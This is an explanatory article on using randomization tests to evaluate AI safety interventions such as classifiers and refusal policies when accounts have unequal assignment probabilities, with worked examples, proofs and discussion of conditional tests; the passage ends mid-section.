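# Comparing AI safety interventions with randomization tests when assignment probabilities are unequal

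## Staged release, random assignment and the comparison to be made

A randomization test is a statistical test for experiments in which chance decides who receives a treatment. The analyst assumes the treatment had no effect and calculates what the result would have been under the other possible random assignments. If few of those assignments would have produced a difference as large as the one observed, that is evidence that the treatment had an effect. Developers of AI systems can use the method to compare safety interventions, which are changes meant to reduce harm, such as a classifier that blocks dangerous answers, a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model), a different refusal policy or a retrained model. The comparison is complicated by users often having unequal chances of receiving the change, because companies release AI systems in stages and treat some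 users more cautiously than others.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a new system to a small group first and widens access later, using the time between to find and fix problems. In June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced that a small group of trusted partners would get the company's new model first, at the request of the US government. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reported that the wider launch was due on July 9, about two weeks later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the September release of the company's next flagship to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow within days. Google held its Gemini 4 Argon model back from the general public at the end of the same month, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over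 safety concerns* (2026).

Developers also stage much smaller changes, such as a revised prompt or a new rule about which tools a model may use. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods for AI systems that act on their own, recommends staged rollouts with automatic criteria for accepting or withdrawing an update. It presents them as a practical way to check a change on real traffic while limiting the damage if it is bad, and it favours stricter gates for high-impact tools than for read-only assistants.

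Staging a release does not by itself show what a change did. The trusted partners in a preview differ from the general public in nearly every respect that matters for safety, so a low rate of misuse among them could be due to the partners or to the safeguards. Comparing one month with the next is little better. Anthropic had this problem in the spring of 2026, when three changes hurt the quality of its coding tool, Claude Code. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, and together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. The company found the early complaints hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback, and its internal evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems. A comparison group drawn at random from the same traffic over the same days would have had the same normal variation.

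Many software companies already have the tools for such a draw. GitLab's *Code Suggestions Model Rollout Guide* recommends that engineers switch on a new model for a percentage of "actors" (such as users) rather than for everyone at once. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* describes exposing 1% of traffic to a change, then 5%, then 10%, with measurements at each step. This kind of planned increase is called a ramp. Microsoft selects the users by running their identifiers through a hash function, a formula whose output is repeatable but looks random.

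### Units and their assignment probabilities

The arms are the versions being compared. A unit is whatever the developer assigns to an arm as a whole, which may be a user, an account, a conversation, a prompt or an organisation. Treated units get the new intervention, and control units keep the existing one.

The choice of unit depends on both technical and commercial considerations. Microsoft cautions that identifiers stored in browser cookies are unstable, since a user who clears them may be assigned to the other arm on the next visit. Some business customers also insist that all their staff see the same product, so their employees cannot be assigned individually. An organisation with 500 employees then counts as one unit, however many conversations those employees hold.

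The assignment probability of unit i, written e_i, is the probability that the unit is treated. Statisticians also call it the propensity score. In an experiment, the developer knows these probabilities because it sets them, but if the release was not randomized, an analyst has to estimate them from the data. A cohort is a group of units with the same assignment probability.

Caution about risk is the most obvious reason that cohorts differ in their assignment probabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that accounts assessed as higher risk get a model that refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests. A similarly cautious developer testing a stricter safeguard might give it to 80% of high-risk accounts and 10% of ordinary ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company launched its Fable 5 model with a deliberately broad classifier for biology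 questions, then rewrote the classifier's rules to let benign uses through. A cautious developer testing a looser safeguard like this would instead try it mostly on accounts it trusts.

Contracts and laws also affect who gets a new model. GitLab lets selected customers opt out of a new model when they cannot switch in time, and OpenAI left GPT-6 Astra off for enterprise customers until an administrator enabled it. Governments can restrict access by country or nationality. *OpenAI Limits Next-Gen Model Release*, by the consultancy Aragon Research, reports that Anthropic had to take Fable 5 offline for all users after an export control directive limited access by foreign nationals. The ramp also creates cohorts, because accounts that enter when the share is 1% have different odds of assignment from accounts that enter at 25%.

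Analysts who ignore these differences can reach badly wrong conclusions. Suppose a service has 1,000 high-risk accounts, 5% of which cause harm in a given month, and 10,000 ordinary accounts, 0.5% of which do. The developer gives a new safeguard to 80% of the high-risk accounts and 10% of the ordinary ones, and the safeguard has no effect. On average, the treated arm will have 800 high-risk and 1,000 ordinary accounts, of which 45 cause harm, a rate of 2.5%. The control arm will have 200 high-risk and 9,000 ordinary accounts, of which 55 cause harm, a rate of 0.6%. The safeguard appears to quadruple the rate of harm only because the developer gave it to a larger share of the high-risk accounts.

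### The design as a formula

Under independent assignment, the developer draws each unit's arm separately, as if tossing a coin with that unit's own bias. Statisticians also call this a Bernoulli trial design. Write W_i = 1 if unit i is treated and W_i = 0 if it is a control, and let w stand for one complete list of ones and zeros for all N units. Branson and Bind (2017), in *Randomization-based Inference for Bernoulli-Trial Experiments and Implications for Observational Studies*, write the probability of drawing exactly that list as a product:

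P(W = w) = ∏ e_i^(w_i) · (1 − e_i)^(1 − w_i), with 0 < e_i < 1 for every unit

The probability of an assignment is the product of e_i for each treated unit and 1 − e_i for each control unit. Suppose three units have treatment probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The chance that only the first unit gets the intervention is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648. The chance that only the second unit gets it is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.018, which is 36 times smaller. If each unit's treatment probability were 0.5, the same eight assignments would be possible, but each would have a probability of 0.125.

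Every e_i must lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the comparison has to exclude any unit whose assignment is certain. A customer who has opted out has a probability of 0, and an account that always gets the stricter safeguard has a probability of 1. Neither can be assigned to the other arm, so its outcome there cannot be observed. This exclusion is awkward for safety work, because the accounts a developer worries about most may be the ones it is least willing to randomize.

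Independence can also fail in less visible ways. Microsoft describes a tool that tries a couple of hundred seeds, the starting values for its hash function, and keeps the one under which the arms looked most alike before the experiment. This makes the comparison more precise, but the assignments are no longer independent, so the product formula no longer gives the right probabilities.

### Harm and wrongful refusal

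A safety comparison needs at least two outcomes. The first is a harm rate, such as the share of accounts that obtained prohibited help with a cyberattack. The second is the rate of wrongly refused requests, such as the share of legitimate requests that the system blocked. The second is needed because a model that refused every request would have a harm rate of zero but be useless.

OpenAI said it ran the GPT‑5.6 preview to learn whether its safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still finish their normal work. Published figures often cover only one of these. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the new model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that try to trick models into cyber misuse, compared with 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. That is a large gain, but a refusal rate on harmful requests doesn't measure how many harmless ones the model turns away. OpenAI's *Safety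 overview* (2026) separately reports an improvement both in handling unsafe requests safely and in avoiding unnecessary refusals of harmless ones.

Live traffic is harder to score than a test set, because nobody has labelled the requests in advance. Someone has to judge which refused requests were legitimate, preferably without knowing which arm they came from. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks can slow or pause legitimate work as well as stop it, so counting only refusals would miss some of the disruption.

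### Two outcomes for every unit

For any outcome measured, each unit i has two potential outcomes, Y_i(1) if it is treated and Y_i(0) if it is a control. The experiment reveals only one of them. This notation assumes that a unit's outcome depends only on its own assignment. If one unit's assignment affects another unit's outcome, this is called interference.

A made-up example that shows both values illustrates the definitions. The numbers come from EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Randomization Inference*, a guide for researchers who run field experiments, which takes them from a textbook by the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green.

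| Unit | Y_i(0), if control | Y_i(1), if treated | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 | −5 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 6 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 7 | 15 | 30 | 15 |

The sample average effect is the mean of the last column:

τ = (1/N) ∑ [Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)]

Here it is 35/7 = 5. No real experimenter could compute it this way, since half of the table would be missing.

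A test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim of no effect that the data may contradict. The sharp null is that the intervention changes no unit's outcome, so Y_i(1) = Y_i(0) for every i. The average null, or weak null, is that τ = 0. The sharp null implies the average null, but the average null can be true when the sharp null is false. For example, in an experiment on units 1 and 4 alone, the effects would be 5 and −5, which average to zero. A safeguard could have effects like these if it protected some users and drove others to something worse.

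### What the random draw can justify

The British statistician Ronald Fisher saw that the experimenter's own random draw can justify a test, without any theory of how outcomes vary from unit to unit. Suppose that the draw in the example treats units 1 and 7. Their outcomes are 15 and 30, which average 22.5, while the outcomes of the five controls average 16. The experimenter wants to know whether chance alone could have produced this difference of 6.5.

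Under the sharp null, each of the seven units would have had the same outcome in either arm. The experimenter can therefore fill in the missing half of the table and calculate the difference that every other draw would have given. EGAP's design always treats two of the seven units, which allows 21 equally likely draws. Five of them give a difference of 6.5 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 5/21, or about 0.24. Counting differences that large in either direction gives a two-sided p-value of 8/21, or about 0.38. Neither is close to the usual 0.05 threshold for rejecting a null, even though the intervention changed the outcomes of five of the seven units. Seven units are too few to distinguish a moderate effect from chance.

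The 21 differences form the reference distribution. To build it, the analyst had to know how the draw worked, but did not have to assume a bell curve, have a large sample, or treat the seven units as representative of any others. When units have unequal probabilities of assignment, some draws are more likely than others, and the analyst has to weight them by their probability. Branson and Bind note that most earlier work on randomization tests had assumed equal probabilities, either across all units or within groups of them, and their paper sets out the general case.

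In the 1920s, the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman, writing about field trials of crops, imagined the yield that each plot would give under each variety and asked how well an experiment could estimate the average difference. He allowed plots to respond differently to the same variety. His analysis concerns τ, while Fisher's test concerns the sharp null, and both rely on random assignment.

### What a developer wants to know

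After an experiment, a developer may want to know whether the intervention affected any of the units, how much it changed their outcomes on average, and whether the same will hold for later users or models. People easily confuse these questions because a sentence such as "the new classifier reduces harm" can answer any of them.

Random assignment with known probabilities is enough to assess whether anything changed among the units that took part, and by how much on average, provided that the units did not interfere with one another and the developer recorded the outcomes properly. Branson and Bind limit their method to effects in the finite sample at hand.

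Predicting later results takes further assumptions. Microsoft, which often tries changes first on "dogfood" users (a company's own early testers), strongly advises against concluding that the results will apply exactly to the general population. The gap could be wider for AI safeguards. Vetted partners have little reason to attack a system, so a preview confined to them may contain almost none of the behaviour the safeguard is meant to stop. Drawing the units at random from all current users would help, but next year's users may still behave differently, and attackers learn over time. Models also change quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra ten weeks after it began the GPT‑5.6 preview, and a classifier that worked well with the older model might do better or worse with the newer one.

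## Theory: an exact test when each unit has its own probability

Branson and Bind's test extends the seven-unit calculation to any design with independent assignment, even if every unit has a different assignment probability. The analyst adds up the probabilities of the draws that give a large enough difference, instead of counting those draws.

### The test step by step

1. Record the design. This means the assignment probability e_i of every unit, and any assignments that the developer ruled out in advance.
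2. Choose a test statistic t(y, w), which is a number calculated from the list of outcomes y and the list of arms w. A common choice is the average outcome of the treated units minus the average outcome of the controls.
3. Assume that the sharp null is true, leave the observed outcomes as they are, and recalculate the statistic for every other assignment that could have occurred.
4. Add up the probabilities of all the assignments for which the statistic is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

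The result is the two-sided p-value:

p = ∑ P(W = w), summed over every w with |t(y, w)| ≥ |t_obs|

Here P(W = w) is the product formula from the previous section.

The difference between averages is undefined if every unit lands in the same arm. Branson and Bind either set the statistic to zero in those two cases or assume that the developer would have redrawn the assignment. Under that assumption, the analyst divides the probabilities of the other assignments by 1 − ∏ e_i − ∏ (1 − e_i), so that they sum to one.

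### Ten units with ten coins

Branson and Bind illustrate the test with ten simulated units, whose assignment probabilities run from 0.1 to 0.9. The treatment raises every unit's outcome by 0.5, but the analyst sees only this:

| Unit | e_i | Arm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | control | −0.56 |
| 2 | 0.2 | treated | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.3 | treated | 2.06 |
| 4 | 0.4 | control | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.5 | control | 0.13 |
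| 6 | 0.5 | treated | 2.22 |
| 7 | 0.6 | treated | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.7 | treated | −0.77 |
| 9 | 0.8 | control | −0.69 |
| 10 | 0.9 | treated | 0.05 |

The treated units average 0.80 and the controls −0.26, a difference of 1.06. Ten units allow 2^10 = 1,024 assignments, or 1,022 without the two that put every unit in the same arm. In 164 of these, the difference is at least 1.06 in either direction. The probabilities of those 164 assignments add up to 0.12, which is the p-value.

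Treating all the assignments as equally likely would give a p-value of 164/1,022, or 0.16. In fact, the most likely assignments each have a probability of about 0.023, roughly 16,000 times that of the least likely. In this example the mistake makes the evidence look slightly weaker than it is. With other data, as a later example shows, it can produce what looks like overwhelming evidence for an effect that does not exist.

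The mistake is easy to make because much statistical software offers a permutation test, which shuffles the arm labels and treats every shuffle as equally likely. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, complain that statisticians use "permutation test" and "randomization test" interchangeably. In their usage, "randomization" refers to the physical act that assigned the units, and "permutation" to a way of computing the answer. The two tests coincide in the usual textbook example, where half the units are randomly chosen for treatment and every choice is equally likely, but they can give different answers when units have different probabilities of treatment.

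### Why the test is valid

A test is valid if it rejects a true null no more often than its stated level. To prove that this test is valid, suppose the sharp null is true. Then only the assignment changes from one run of the experiment to the next, and the outcomes stay the same. Let T be the absolute value of the statistic, and let G(t) be the probability that a draw from the design gives T ≥ t. The p-value is G evaluated at the observed T.

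Now pick a level α, such as 0.05, and let c be the smallest possible value of T for which G(c) ≤ α. Because G never increases as t increases, the p-value is α or less exactly when the observed T is c or more. Therefore

P(p ≤ α) = P(T ≥ c) = G(c) ≤ α

If there is no such c, the p-value can never be as small as α and the test never rejects.

The argument requires only that the real assignment came from the same distribution the analyst used to calculate G. It holds for any set of coin biases, any distribution of outcomes and any number of units. Zhang and Zhao prove a more general version, in which the assignments need not be independent as long as the analyst knows their distribution. That version covers Microsoft's practice of trying a couple of hundred seeds and keeping the best one, if the analyst repeats the whole search for every redraw.

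The analyst also has to choose the test before seeing the outcomes. In *A conditional randomization test to account for covariate imbalance in randomized experiments*, Hennessy, Dasgupta and colleagues (2015) study tests that use only some of the possible assignments. They warn that an experimenter who has seen the results could choose those assignments, perhaps subconsciously, to get a preferred answer. Trying ten statistics and reporting the smallest p-value would cause a similar problem.

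The logged probabilities must also be correct. *Anytime-Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (Grünwald, Henzi and Lardy, 2022) cites a bound showing that, if they are wrong, the rate of false rejections can exceed α by at most the total variation distance between the true and assumed distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The bound is reassuring for a handful of units, but over many thousands, small errors in each e_i can add up to a large distance, and the bound then guarantees very little.

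### Redrawing instead of listing

A hundred units have about 10^30 possible assignments, which is far too many to list. The analyst can instead have a computer toss the same biased coins M times and recalculate the statistic each time. If B of these redraws give a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one, the p-value is

p = (1 + B) / (1 + M)

The extra 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the real assignment as one of the draws. As Grünwald and colleagues explain, the real assignment and the M redraws all come from the same distribution under the null, so the real one is no more likely than any other to rank near the top. Its chance of being in the top 5% is therefore at most 5%. This holds for any number of redraws, although with only 19 the smallest possible p-value is 1/20.

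Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that using B/M as the p-value usually leads to too many false rejections, even though B/M is an unbiased estimate of the exact p-value. By their formula, an analyst who makes 20 redraws and rejects at 0.05 will reject a true null 2/21 of the time, or 9.5%. The excess shrinks as M grows. Branson and Bind use B/M with 1,000 redraws in their simulations, for which the formula gives 5.1%, an excess too small to matter in a single test.

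The +1 can matter a great deal across thousands of tests, because B/M, the p-value without it, may be exactly zero. In genetics, where researchers often test every gene at once, Phipson and Smyth calculate that 30,000 genes with 1,000 redraws each would yield about 30 p-values of zero even if no gene had any effect. Those zeros would survive any correction for multiple testing. A developer who tracks hundreds of metrics in dozens of cohorts could have the same problem. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, note that the +1 formula is a simple proportion if the analyst counts the observed arrangement as one of the draws.

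Using more redraws makes the estimated p-value vary less from run to run, but it does not make the test more valid. If the exact p-value is 0.05, an analyst with 1,000 redraws will usually get an estimate between 0.036 and 0.064. With 100,000 redraws, the range narrows to about 0.049 to 0.051.

### Harms that either happen or do not

Many safety outcomes are yes or no. Let y_i = 1 if account i caused harm during the experiment and y_i = 0 if it did not, and call the accounts with y_i = 1 harmful units. The simplest statistic is the number of harmful units in the treated arm:

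H = ∑ y_i W_i

Harmless units add zero to this sum in either arm, so it depends only on the harmful ones. Under the sharp null, those units would have been harmful in either arm. The list of harmful units is therefore fixed, and each one is assigned to the treated arm with its own probability e_i, independently of the others. H then has the same distribution as the number of heads in independent tosses of coins with biases e_i. Its mean is the sum of e_i over the harmful units, and its variance is the sum of e_i(1 − e_i) over the same units.

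Suppose a service with a million accounts finds five harmful ones, with assignment probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, and all five are controls. Under the sharp null, the probability of this is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.020, which is the one-sided p-value for the claim that the intervention prevents harm. The other 999,995 accounts do not enter the calculation. The table compares the full reference distribution with the one obtained by giving all five accounts their average probability, 0.42.

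| Harmful units treated | Probability with the true e_i | Probability with 0.42 for each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.066 |
| 1 | 0.227 | 0.238 |
| 2 | 0.435 | 0.344 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.249 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.013 |

Averaging the probabilities spreads the distribution out. Here it raises the p-value from 0.020 to 0.066, above the usual 0.05 threshold. When none of the harmful units is treated, averaging can never make the p-value too small, because the product of five positive numbers is never more than the fifth power of their average.

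An analyst who used the average probability over all million accounts, instead of the five accounts' own probabilities, could get a result that is too high or too low. If that average were 0.1, the calculation would give 0.9^5, or 0.59, and if it were 0.6, it would give 0.4^5, or 0.010.

With more harmful units, a computer can build the exact distribution one coin at a time. Let P_k(h) be the probability of h heads among the first k coins. Then

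P_k(h) = (1 − e_k) · P_(k−1)(h) + e_k · P_(k−1)(h − 1)

The count of heads after k coins is h if it was already h and the kth coin came up tails, or if it was h − 1 and the kth coin came up heads. The calculation takes a fraction of a second for a few hundred harmful units and requires no redraws.

Leaving out the harmless units simplifies the arithmetic, but the developer still has to monitor every account for harm, and equally closely in both arms. If the new safeguard also made harm easier to spot, treated accounts would be more likely to appear on the list of harmful ones, and the list would then depend on the random assignment.

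### Pooling cohorts with different risks

In the earlier example, a useless safeguard appeared to quadruple the rate of harm. A larger version of it lets the analyst compare two remedies. Take a service with 90,000 low-risk accounts, of which 0.1% cause harm, and 10,000 high-risk accounts, of which 2% do. The developer gives a new safeguard to low-risk accounts with probability 0.1 and to high-risk accounts with probability 0.9, and the safeguard does nothing. On average, the experiment comes out like this:

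| Cohort | Treated | Harmful treated | Controls | Harmful controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 9,000 | 9 | 81,000 | 81 |
| High-risk | 9,000 | 180 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Both | 18,000 | 189 (1.05%) | 82,000 | 101 (0.12%) |

The raw rate of harm is more than eight times as high in the treated arm, although the two arms have identical rates within each cohort. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Zhong, Huang and Rubin (2025) explain in *Fisher's Randomization Test for Causality with General Types of Treatments* that an outcome can be unrelated to treatment among similar units but related to it in the pooled data, or the other way round.

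We can remove the distortion by weighting each outcome by one over the unit's probability of being assigned to the arm it received. The 9 harmful treated accounts in the low-risk cohort then represent 9/0.1 = 90 accounts, and the 180 in the high-risk cohort represent 180/0.9 = 200, for a total of 290 out of 100,000. The harmful control accounts give 81/0.9 + 20/0.1 = 290 as well, so both arms have a weighted rate of 0.29%.

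The randomization test accounts for unequal assignment probabilities by using them to build the reference distribution. Under the true design, the expected number of harmful accounts in the treated arm is 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 200 = 189, exactly the number in the table, so the count gives no evidence that the safeguard had an effect. An analyst who shuffled the labels across all 100,000 accounts would instead expect about 52, with a standard deviation of about 6.5. The observed 189 would then be about 21 standard deviations too high, and the analyst would conclude with great confidence that a useless safeguard caused harm.

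### Choosing and centring the statistic

The test is valid with any statistic, but a poor choice can leave the analyst unable to detect a real effect. If the safeguard in the example instead halved the rate of harm in both cohorts, the treated arm would have on average 4.5 harmful low-risk accounts and 90 harmful high-risk ones, while the controls would still have 81 and 20. The raw rates would be 0.53% for the treated arm and 0.12% for the controls, so the safeguard would appear to make harm about four times as common even though it prevents half of it.

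Suppose the analyst's statistic is the absolute value of the raw difference, which is 0.40 percentage points. Under the sharp null, redraws from the true design would give an average difference of about 0.49 points, because the high-risk accounts are mostly assigned to the treated arm. The standard deviation would be about 0.03, so nearly all the redraws are further from zero than the observed difference, and the p-value is about 0.999. The test is still valid, in that it would not reject a true null too often. But the safeguard's benefit has moved the difference closer to zero, which counts as weaker evidence against the null with this statistic.

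The solution is to measure distance from the centre of the reference distribution instead of from zero. For a count of harmful units, the centred statistic is

S = H − ∑ e_i, with the sum over harmful units

The experiment now has an average of 85.5 harmful low-risk accounts and 110 harmful high-risk ones, so the expected number in the treated arm is 0.1 × 85.5 + 0.9 × 110 = 107.55. The observed number averages 94.5, about 13 fewer. The standard deviation is √(195.5 × 0.09), or about 4.2, so the result is 3.1 standard deviations below its expected value, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.002. These figures are averages, and a single experiment would typically land within about one standard deviation of them.

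The uncentred statistic fails here because of the absolute value. Centring subtracts the same number from every redraw and so does not change their order. A one-sided test for an unusually low raw difference would therefore have found the benefit, with a p-value of about 0.001. Doubling the smaller of the two one-sided p-values also gives a valid two-sided test. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which is the weighted comparison of the two arms, needs no centring because each harmful unit's contribution before averaging, (W_i − e_i) / (e_i(1 − e_i)), has a mean of zero under the sharp null. In the example, e_i(1 − e_i) is 0.09 in both cohorts, so the estimator is a multiple of S and gives the same p-value.

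The same problem arises in clinical trials, where methods for balancing the arms can unintentionally give successive patients different chances of treatment. Kaiser (2012), in *Dynamic randomization and a randomization model for clinical trials data*, shows that the reference distribution of the usual effect estimate is then not centred on zero. This does not change the rate of false rejections, but it may reduce the power (the chance of detecting a real effect). Kaiser cites documents from a 2008 meeting of a US drug advisory committee, in which a standard regression gave p = 0.046 for one endpoint and the randomization test gave p = 0.15.

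*Randomization in the age of platform trials* (Kuznetsova, Ross and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of a similar trial in which the randomization test had 80% power instead of 90%. The assignment method was supposed to give one treatment to a third of patients, but the chance of receiving it was between 0.1 and 0.2 for the first, third and fourth patients and very high for the second and fifth.

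Kaiser suggests including the assignment probabilities as an extra variable in the regression, but thinks it is better to avoid designs in which these probabilities vary. A developer with good reasons to treat high-risk accounts differently can't avoid such designs, so has to choose a suitable statistic.

A good statistic also removes variation unrelated to the intervention. Zhang and Zhao demonstrate this with a trial in an Australian hospital that withdrew weekend services such as physiotherapy from six wards, one ward a month, in random order, as in a small staged release. There were only 720 possible orders, so the p-value could not be smaller than 1/720, or 0.0014. The plain difference in patients' length of stay gave p = 0.083. Adjusting for ward lowered this to 0.004, and adjusting for both ward and month gave 0.007.

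Stays got longer throughout the trial, so the statistic that adjusted only for the ward had a reference distribution centred well away from zero. All three tests were still valid, because Zhang and Zhao compared each statistic with its own reference distribution. An ordinary linear regression, which has no such guarantee of validity, gave p-values of 0.0001 or less with all three statistics, including the plain difference.

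Analysts can also base the statistic on a predictive model. A developer might predict each account's risk from its behaviour before the experiment, then compare how far outcomes in the two arms depart from the predictions. Grünwald and colleagues point out that a badly fitting model reduces only the power of the test, since the p-value is valid for any statistic. The main drawback is computing time, because the analyst has to refit the model for every redraw if fitting it uses the arm labels.

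### Models that answer at random

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request may get a harmful answer on one run and a harmless one on the next. This seems to be a problem for the sharp null. Suppose both versions of a model produce harm in 2% of conversations, independently and at random. About 4% of conversations would then have turned out differently in the other arm, so the sharp null is strictly false, even though the intervention has changed nothing a developer would care about.

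The test is still usable because it is also valid for a broader hypothesis, which Zhong and colleagues write as Y ⊥ W | X. This means that the outcomes Y are independent of the arms W given the characteristics X that determined the assignment probabilities. In their example, each unit's two potential outcomes are separate draws from the same bell curve. The two outcomes are practically never equal, but the observed outcomes have the same distribution whichever arm the units receive.

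Suppose the outcomes are independent of the arms. Then, among runs of the experiment that produce the same list of outcomes, the arms still follow the design's probabilities. The earlier proof therefore applies to those runs, and the chance of a p-value of α or less is at most α. Since this is true for every list of outcomes, it is true overall.

The outcomes also do not have to be independent of one another. If a server fault causes thousands of accounts to fail on the same afternoon, the test stays valid as long as the fault was unrelated to which accounts were treated. Many standard tests assume independent outcomes and would be misleading here.

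Rejecting this broader hypothesis means that the arm affected the distribution of outcomes in some way. Zhong and colleagues caution that the average may not have changed. For example, a new model might have the same average severity score as the old one but more answers at both extremes. An analyst who wants to detect a change in the average should choose a statistic sensitive to averages, but even then a rejection does not prove that the average changed.

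### More than two arms

Developers often want to compare several candidate safeguards with the existing one in a single experiment. Unit i then has probability e_ik of being assigned to arm k, and its probabilities sum to one across the arms. The analyst redraws each unit's arm from that unit's own probabilities, and the rest of the test is unchanged. Zhang and Zhao's proof covers this case because it allows any known distribution of assignments. Zhong and colleagues also allow treatments that vary continuously, which could include the score above which a classifier blocks an answer.

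For yes-or-no harms, one reasonable statistic compares the observed number of harmful units in each arm, O_k, with its expected number E_k, the sum of e_ik over all the harmful units:

Q = ∑ (O_k − E_k)² / E_k, summed over the arms

A small p-value is evidence that the arms are not all equivalent, but it does not identify which arms differ. To compare two arms, the analyst can exclude the units assigned to the others and rescale each remaining unit's probabilities for those two arms so that they sum to one. For example, an account might have a probability of 0.6 for the existing safeguard, 0.3 for a new classifier and 0.1 for a retrained model. Given that it did not get the retrained model, the probability that it got the classifier is 0.3/0.9, or one third.

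Comparing several candidates with one control arm is also a good reason to make the assignment probabilities unequal. Kuznetsova and colleagues study platform trials, which test several drugs at once, often against a shared control group. They cite US Food and Drug Administration guidance describing a design in which the control group is √K times as large as each of the K treatment groups, because every comparison uses the controls. A developer who followed that ratio while testing four new classifiers against the existing one would give the existing one twice as much traffic as each new one. Four comparisons also mean four chances of a false alarm, so the developer could require a p-value below 0.0125 in each to limit the overall risk to 5%.

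## Simulation: restricting the test to assignments like the one observed

The randomization test described so far draws from every assignment the coins could have produced, including many quite unlike the real one. An analyst can instead draw only assignments that share some feature with the real one, such as the number of units treated in each cohort. Statisticians call this a conditional randomization test. It can be much more powerful, but the analyst has to choose the feature before seeing the outcomes and rescale the probabilities correctly.

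### Why some assignments are more relevant

*A conditional randomization test to account for covariate imbalance in randomized experiments*, by Hennessy and colleagues, gives an example in which an experimenter randomly selects 50 people to treat from a group of 50 men and 50 women. Men tend to have higher outcomes than women, and by chance 35 of the treated people are men, so the treated group will probably have the higher average even if the treatment does nothing. Among assignments this unbalanced, an ordinary test at the 5% level would reject a true null about 20% of the time. The test is still valid overall because it rejects less than 5% of the time when the assignment is well balanced.

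The experimenter can see the imbalance before looking at any outcomes and correct for it by redrawing only assignments with 35 treated men. A developer would face the same problem if unusually many high-risk accounts were assigned to the treated arm by chance.

Hennessy and colleagues checked this by simulating 100 units in two groups of 50, with very different typical outcomes. They fixed the number of treated units from the first group at 25, 30, 35 or 40 and measured how often each test rejected a true null. The ordinary test of the raw difference rejected too rarely at 25 and too often at the other values, while the conditional test rejected 5% of the time at all four.

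Analysts can also correct for imbalance by using a statistic that compares the arms within each group and averages the results. In the same simulation this worked almost as well, although it rejected too often when 40 of the 50 treated units came from one group. Its power, averaged over all draws, was practically the same as the conditional test's. Branson and Miratrix (2018), in *Randomization Tests that Condition on Non-Categorical Covariate Balance*, found a similar equivalence for continuous characteristics, which for a developer might include an account's past risk score. They recommend either approach over an ordinary test with an unadjusted statistic. *ML-assisted Randomization Tests for Detecting Treatment Effects in A/B Experiments* (2025) proposes conditioning on imbalance in A/B experiments, the randomized comparisons that online companies run.

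### Why the restricted test is valid

Any feature of the assignment sorts all the possible assignments into sets S_1, S_2 and so on. If the feature is the number of treated units, for example, one set contains every assignment that treats six units. Suppose the real assignment falls in the set S_b. It is then a draw from the original design restricted to S_b, which is another known distribution, so the earlier proof applies within the set. Adding up over the sets gives

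P(p ≤ α) = ∑ P(p ≤ α | W ∈ S_b) · P(W ∈ S_b) ≤ α ∑ P(W ∈ S_b) = α

The argument requires that the sets do not overlap. Zhang and Zhao stress that every assignment in a set must lead the analyst to that set. Suppose the analyst accepts any redraw whose treated count is within 10 of the real count. A real count of 500 would allow redraws from 490 to 510, but a real count of 510 would allow 500 to 520. These ranges overlap, so the proof fails. Bins chosen in advance, such as 491 to 510 and 511 to 530, avoid the problem.

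Each set must also be large enough for the p-value to reach 0.05, which takes at least 20 assignments if they are equally likely. If they are not, the p-value cannot be smaller than the total probability of the set's most extreme assignments divided by the probability of the whole set.

### Rescaling the probabilities

The probabilities of the assignments in the chosen set S add up to less than one, so the analyst has to divide by their total:

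p = ∑ P(W = w) / P(W ∈ S), summed over every w in S with |t(y, w)| ≥ |t_obs|

Branson and Bind omit this division from their printed formula for the conditional p-value, although they give the rescaled probabilities elsewhere in the paper and use them in their worked example. That example has ten units, with assignment probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, and the real draw treated six of them. There are 210 ways to treat six of the ten units, and their probabilities add up to 0.22. The correct conditional p-value is 0.17. Without the division it would be about 0.04, which would wrongly count as significant.

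The error gets worse as the experiment grows, because any given treated count becomes less likely. With 100,000 accounts whose assignment probabilities are all 0.1 or 0.9, no treated count has a probability above about 0.004. A test using the formula without the division would then reject the null whatever the data.

Fixing the total number treated also changes each unit's own chance of treatment. If two accounts have assignment probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and exactly one is treated, the chance that it is the first is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) discusses the same shift in survey sampling, where researchers who want particular inclusion probabilities in a fixed-size sample have to start from different ones. For a two-sided conditional test, the analyst should therefore centre the statistic on its average within the restricted set of assignments,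 not the average calculated from the original e_i.

### Cohorts with a single probability each

The conditional test becomes very simple if all the units in a cohort have the same assignment probability. Suppose cohort c has N_c units, of which n_c are treated, and each had probability e_c. The probability of the whole assignment is

P(W = w) = ∏ e_c^(n_c) · (1 − e_c)^(N_c − n_c), multiplied over the cohorts

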